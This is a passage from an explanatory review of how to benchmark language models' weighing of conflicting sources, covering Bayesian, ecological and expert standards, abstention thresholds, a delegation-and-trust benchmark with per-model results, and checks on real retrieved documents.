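The model may also have its own prior about the answer. Schuster and colleagues limited this problem by using fictional entities with equally plausible values for each fact, and by removing names that had a Wikipedia article. A tester can check for a remaining preference by asking each question without any reports. If the model knows something about the answer, the tester can add its measured prior log-odds to the reference. This makes the test fair for how the model combines evidence, but doesn't test whether its prior was reasonable.

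When a source's reliability is unknown, there may be no single correct posterior. If a source has been right in seven of eight reports, someone who initially thought every reliability equally likely should estimate that it is 80 percent reliable. Someone more sceptical, who started as if they had already seen four more correct reports and four wrong ones, should estimate 67 percent. If a second source, known to be 75 percent reliable, disagrees with the first, the first person should follow the first source and the sceptic should follow the second, so a test shouldn't mark either choice as an error.

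A test can still score a model on what all reasonable priors have in common, for example that a source with a better record deserves more weight and that an exact copy adds nothing. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* takes this approach when it scores the direction of a model's adjustments, because the correct size depends on the model. The model faces five changes in each of three tasks, and it gains a point for each shift in the right direction and loses one for each shift in the wrong direction.

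Another option is to ask the model for its own prior and estimates of how likely the evidence would be under each answer, then apply Bayes' rule to them. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) does this, but extreme estimates can make the test too easy. In one of its studies, 99.0 percent of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o were infinite, so Bayes' rule required certainty almost regardless of the prior.

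A model's consistency with its own estimates is also a weaker standard than accuracy, because a model can be consistently wrong. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests the two separately and finds that models answering without reasoning did poorly on both.

### When the right response is not to answer

A model that can abstain should answer only if its probability of being right is high enough:

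answer if probability > 1 − (cost of abstaining ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

If the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when the probability that it is right exceeds 90 percent. It should therefore abstain in case A, where the better answer has a posterior probability of 61 percent. If the penalty for a wrong answer is only twice that for abstaining, the threshold falls to 50 percent and the model should answer. Unless a test states these penalties, we can't determine whether a model that abstains is being cautious or evasive.

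Sometimes the posterior depends on a fact the model hasn't been given. Suppose a 90 percent source says yes, three 75 percent sources say no, and their origins are unknown. The probability of yes could be anywhere from 25 percent, if the three sources worked separately, to 75 percent, if they copied one page. A single number would hide this from the user, so the model should report the disagreement and explain that the answer depends on whether the three sources are independent. The same response suits matters of opinion and conflicts between studies of similar quality.

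A test can measure a model's caution separately from how it weighs sources by asking two questions. Yamin and colleagues first asked the model whether it felt able to make a diagnosis, then what it would choose if it had to.

Offering an "unsure" option also shows whether a model made an error because it was forced to choose. When Metales and colleagues added this option to their questions about invented people, Phi-4 called 33 percent of the false claims true after one report and 96 percent after three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share rose from 11 to 59 percent. The copies led both models to switch from "unsure", an appropriate answer, to "true".

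### Bayesian, ecological and expert standards

Of the three standards, only the Bayesian one gives an exact probability for each case, so testers can use it to measure how large a weighing error is. But that probability is only as accurate as the assumed reliabilities, dependence and prior.

An ecological standard, like Gigerenzer and Brighton's, judges a strategy by its results in the environment where someone will use it, and can include the resources needed to obtain evidence. Applying it requires data on outcomes instead of stated reliabilities. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) shows how much the environment matters: a system relied mostly on one cue after training on problems with ranked cues, but weighted cues nearly equally after training on problems that gave only each cue's direction. Success in one environment doesn't show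 that a model would notice if the environment changed.

The two standards conflict less than the debate over simple rules may suggest. If the prior matches the environment and the calculation includes the resources needed to look things up, the Bayesian choice also has the best expected result in that environment. The standards conflict when these assumptions are wrong, and then the outcomes should count for more.

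Expert judgment is useful for deciding what kind of response a model should give. For the benchmark by Cattan and colleagues, two annotators independently labelled each conflict, discussed their disagreements and passed the result to a third for review. To separate compatible answers from opposing ones, they had to consider whether one person could agree with all of them, which can't be calculated from source reliabilities. However, experts can disagree or share a mistake, and their labels don't specify how much a report should shift a probability. The annotators also saw an answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro had generated from each search result. They were told to treat these answers as optional hints, but the model's errors could still have influenced their labels.

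The Bayesian standard is the best choice for testing how a model weighs sources with stated reliabilities, but outcomes from a particular job matter more when deciding whether to use the model for that job.

### Deciding how far to rely on a partner

Weighing evidence correctly doesn't guarantee a good decision. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which the model worked with an imperfect partner. Each scenario had three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, check the result or pay for a backup. The prompt stated how the partner behaved and what everything cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice for each decision, taking into account its effect on later ones.

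In one scenario, a partner has a 70 percent chance of being good at a type of job. A good partner succeeds 90 percent of the time and a weak one 30 percent. The model can delegate the first job and see the result. A software change then has a 40 percent chance of resetting the partner's ability to good or weak with equal probability. For the last job of this type, a failure costs 12 and a backup costs 3.5.

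| | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the partner is good (percent) | 87.5 | 25 |
| The same after the software change | 72.5 | 35 |
| Probability that the last job succeeds | 73.5 | 51 |
| Expected cost of delegating | 3.18 | 5.88 |

The model should delegate after a success and buy the backup after a failure. A wrong choice loses only 0.32 after a success but 2.38 after a failure, so Chu and Huang measured regret as well as accuracy. They expressed regret as a percentage of the difference between the best and worst available choices. The last column shows how often a model paid for a test in 32 scenarios where not testing was best.

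| Model | Best choice (percent) | All three choices best (percent) | Regret (percent) | Unneeded tests (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0 | 96.9 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2 | 81.5 | 3.72 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0 | 74.7 | 2.96 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1 | 77.8 | 1.19 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0 | 62.3 | 6.68 | 29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.0 | 56.5 | 5.19 | 14 |
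| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 | 58.3 | 7.99 | 21 |

Gemini made the best choice more often than DeepSeek, but its regret was about three times as high. Gemini's lead in best choices may be partly because DeepSeek gave more unreadable answers, which counted as errors.

Of the 108 unneeded tests, 61 had no expected benefit, even before subtracting the fee. Their results could change the model's assessment of a partner but not improve its later decisions.

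Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner or in how that evidence arose. The best choice differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and was the same in the other five. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs, but both of its choices were optimal in only 31. In one pair, the best response was to keep an ordinary contract after a success and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini responded to the evidence but bought too much protection in both cases, choosing the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure.

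Chu and Huang gave the models the exact posterior in 24 scenarios to find out whether such errors came from weighing the evidence or from acting on it. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts were six and five. If we judge a model only by its choices, we can therefore mistake difficulty in deciding what to do for difficulty in weighing sources. The benchmark ran each scenario only once per model, so some of these changes could be random.

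Agents that choose their own sources can also fail by collecting poor evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates this failure from errors of weighing, using a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased one. To measure errors of weighing, the paper compares each player's success with that of an ideal reasoner who saw the same evidence. The rest of the shortfall from perfect play came from poor choices of which buttons to press. Extended reasoning reduced the shortfall from weighing by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the shortfall from poor evidence by only 3.0.

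### Checking the results on real documents

Tests with artificial documents can give misleading results. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) found that models used supporting evidence much more than other evidence in two artificial data sets, but behaved differently with real search results.

A test on real documents needs questions whose answers are now known, such as whether a company met its sales forecast, and documents written before the answers came out. Ideally, the answers also came out after the model's training ended. The tester can use some of the questions to estimate how reliable the sources are and how often they copy one another. On the rest, the model should do at least as well as simple rules such as following the best source, tallying, and adding up log-odds. *LEAP* (2026) suggests another comparison for forecasting, in which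 a model judges one piece of evidence at a time and a fixed program combines the judgments.

No exact posterior exists for these questions, but the Brier score still allows a fair comparison. As Shao and colleagues point out, the unavoidable uncertainty is the same for two sets of answers to the same questions, so it cancels out of the difference between their scores. Chance in individual outcomes still adds noise to that difference. In the invented example, if the posterior is known, one copied case is enough to show that Model Y is wrong. With outcomes alone, it would take about 65 such cases for the expected difference between the models to reach two standard errors. The real number would be higher because outcomes of questions about the same event are correlated.

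The tester can run the invariance tests without knowing the outcomes, by reordering real documents, or duplicating or rewording one, and checking whether the answer changes. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) has 5,781 conflicts that could be used for this, 4,047 of them kept in their original form.

If a model does well on generated cases but badly on real documents, adding each source's estimated reliability to the prompt can help show why. An improvement would suggest that the model had trouble judging how reliable the sources were. If nothing changes, the model may have misread the documents or failed to weigh sources in ordinary text as it does in generated cases.

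The test should also use the same prompt format as the real application. Shao and colleagues reran 998 cases with an instruction not to show any reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5 then answered only 75 almost exactly right, down from 375, and its average answer shrank from 189 tokens to 15. The runs were at different times, so the instruction may not explain the whole drop. Repeating such a test is affordable, because the full set of 14,400 requests cost between $0.43 and $80 for each of the four proprietary models.
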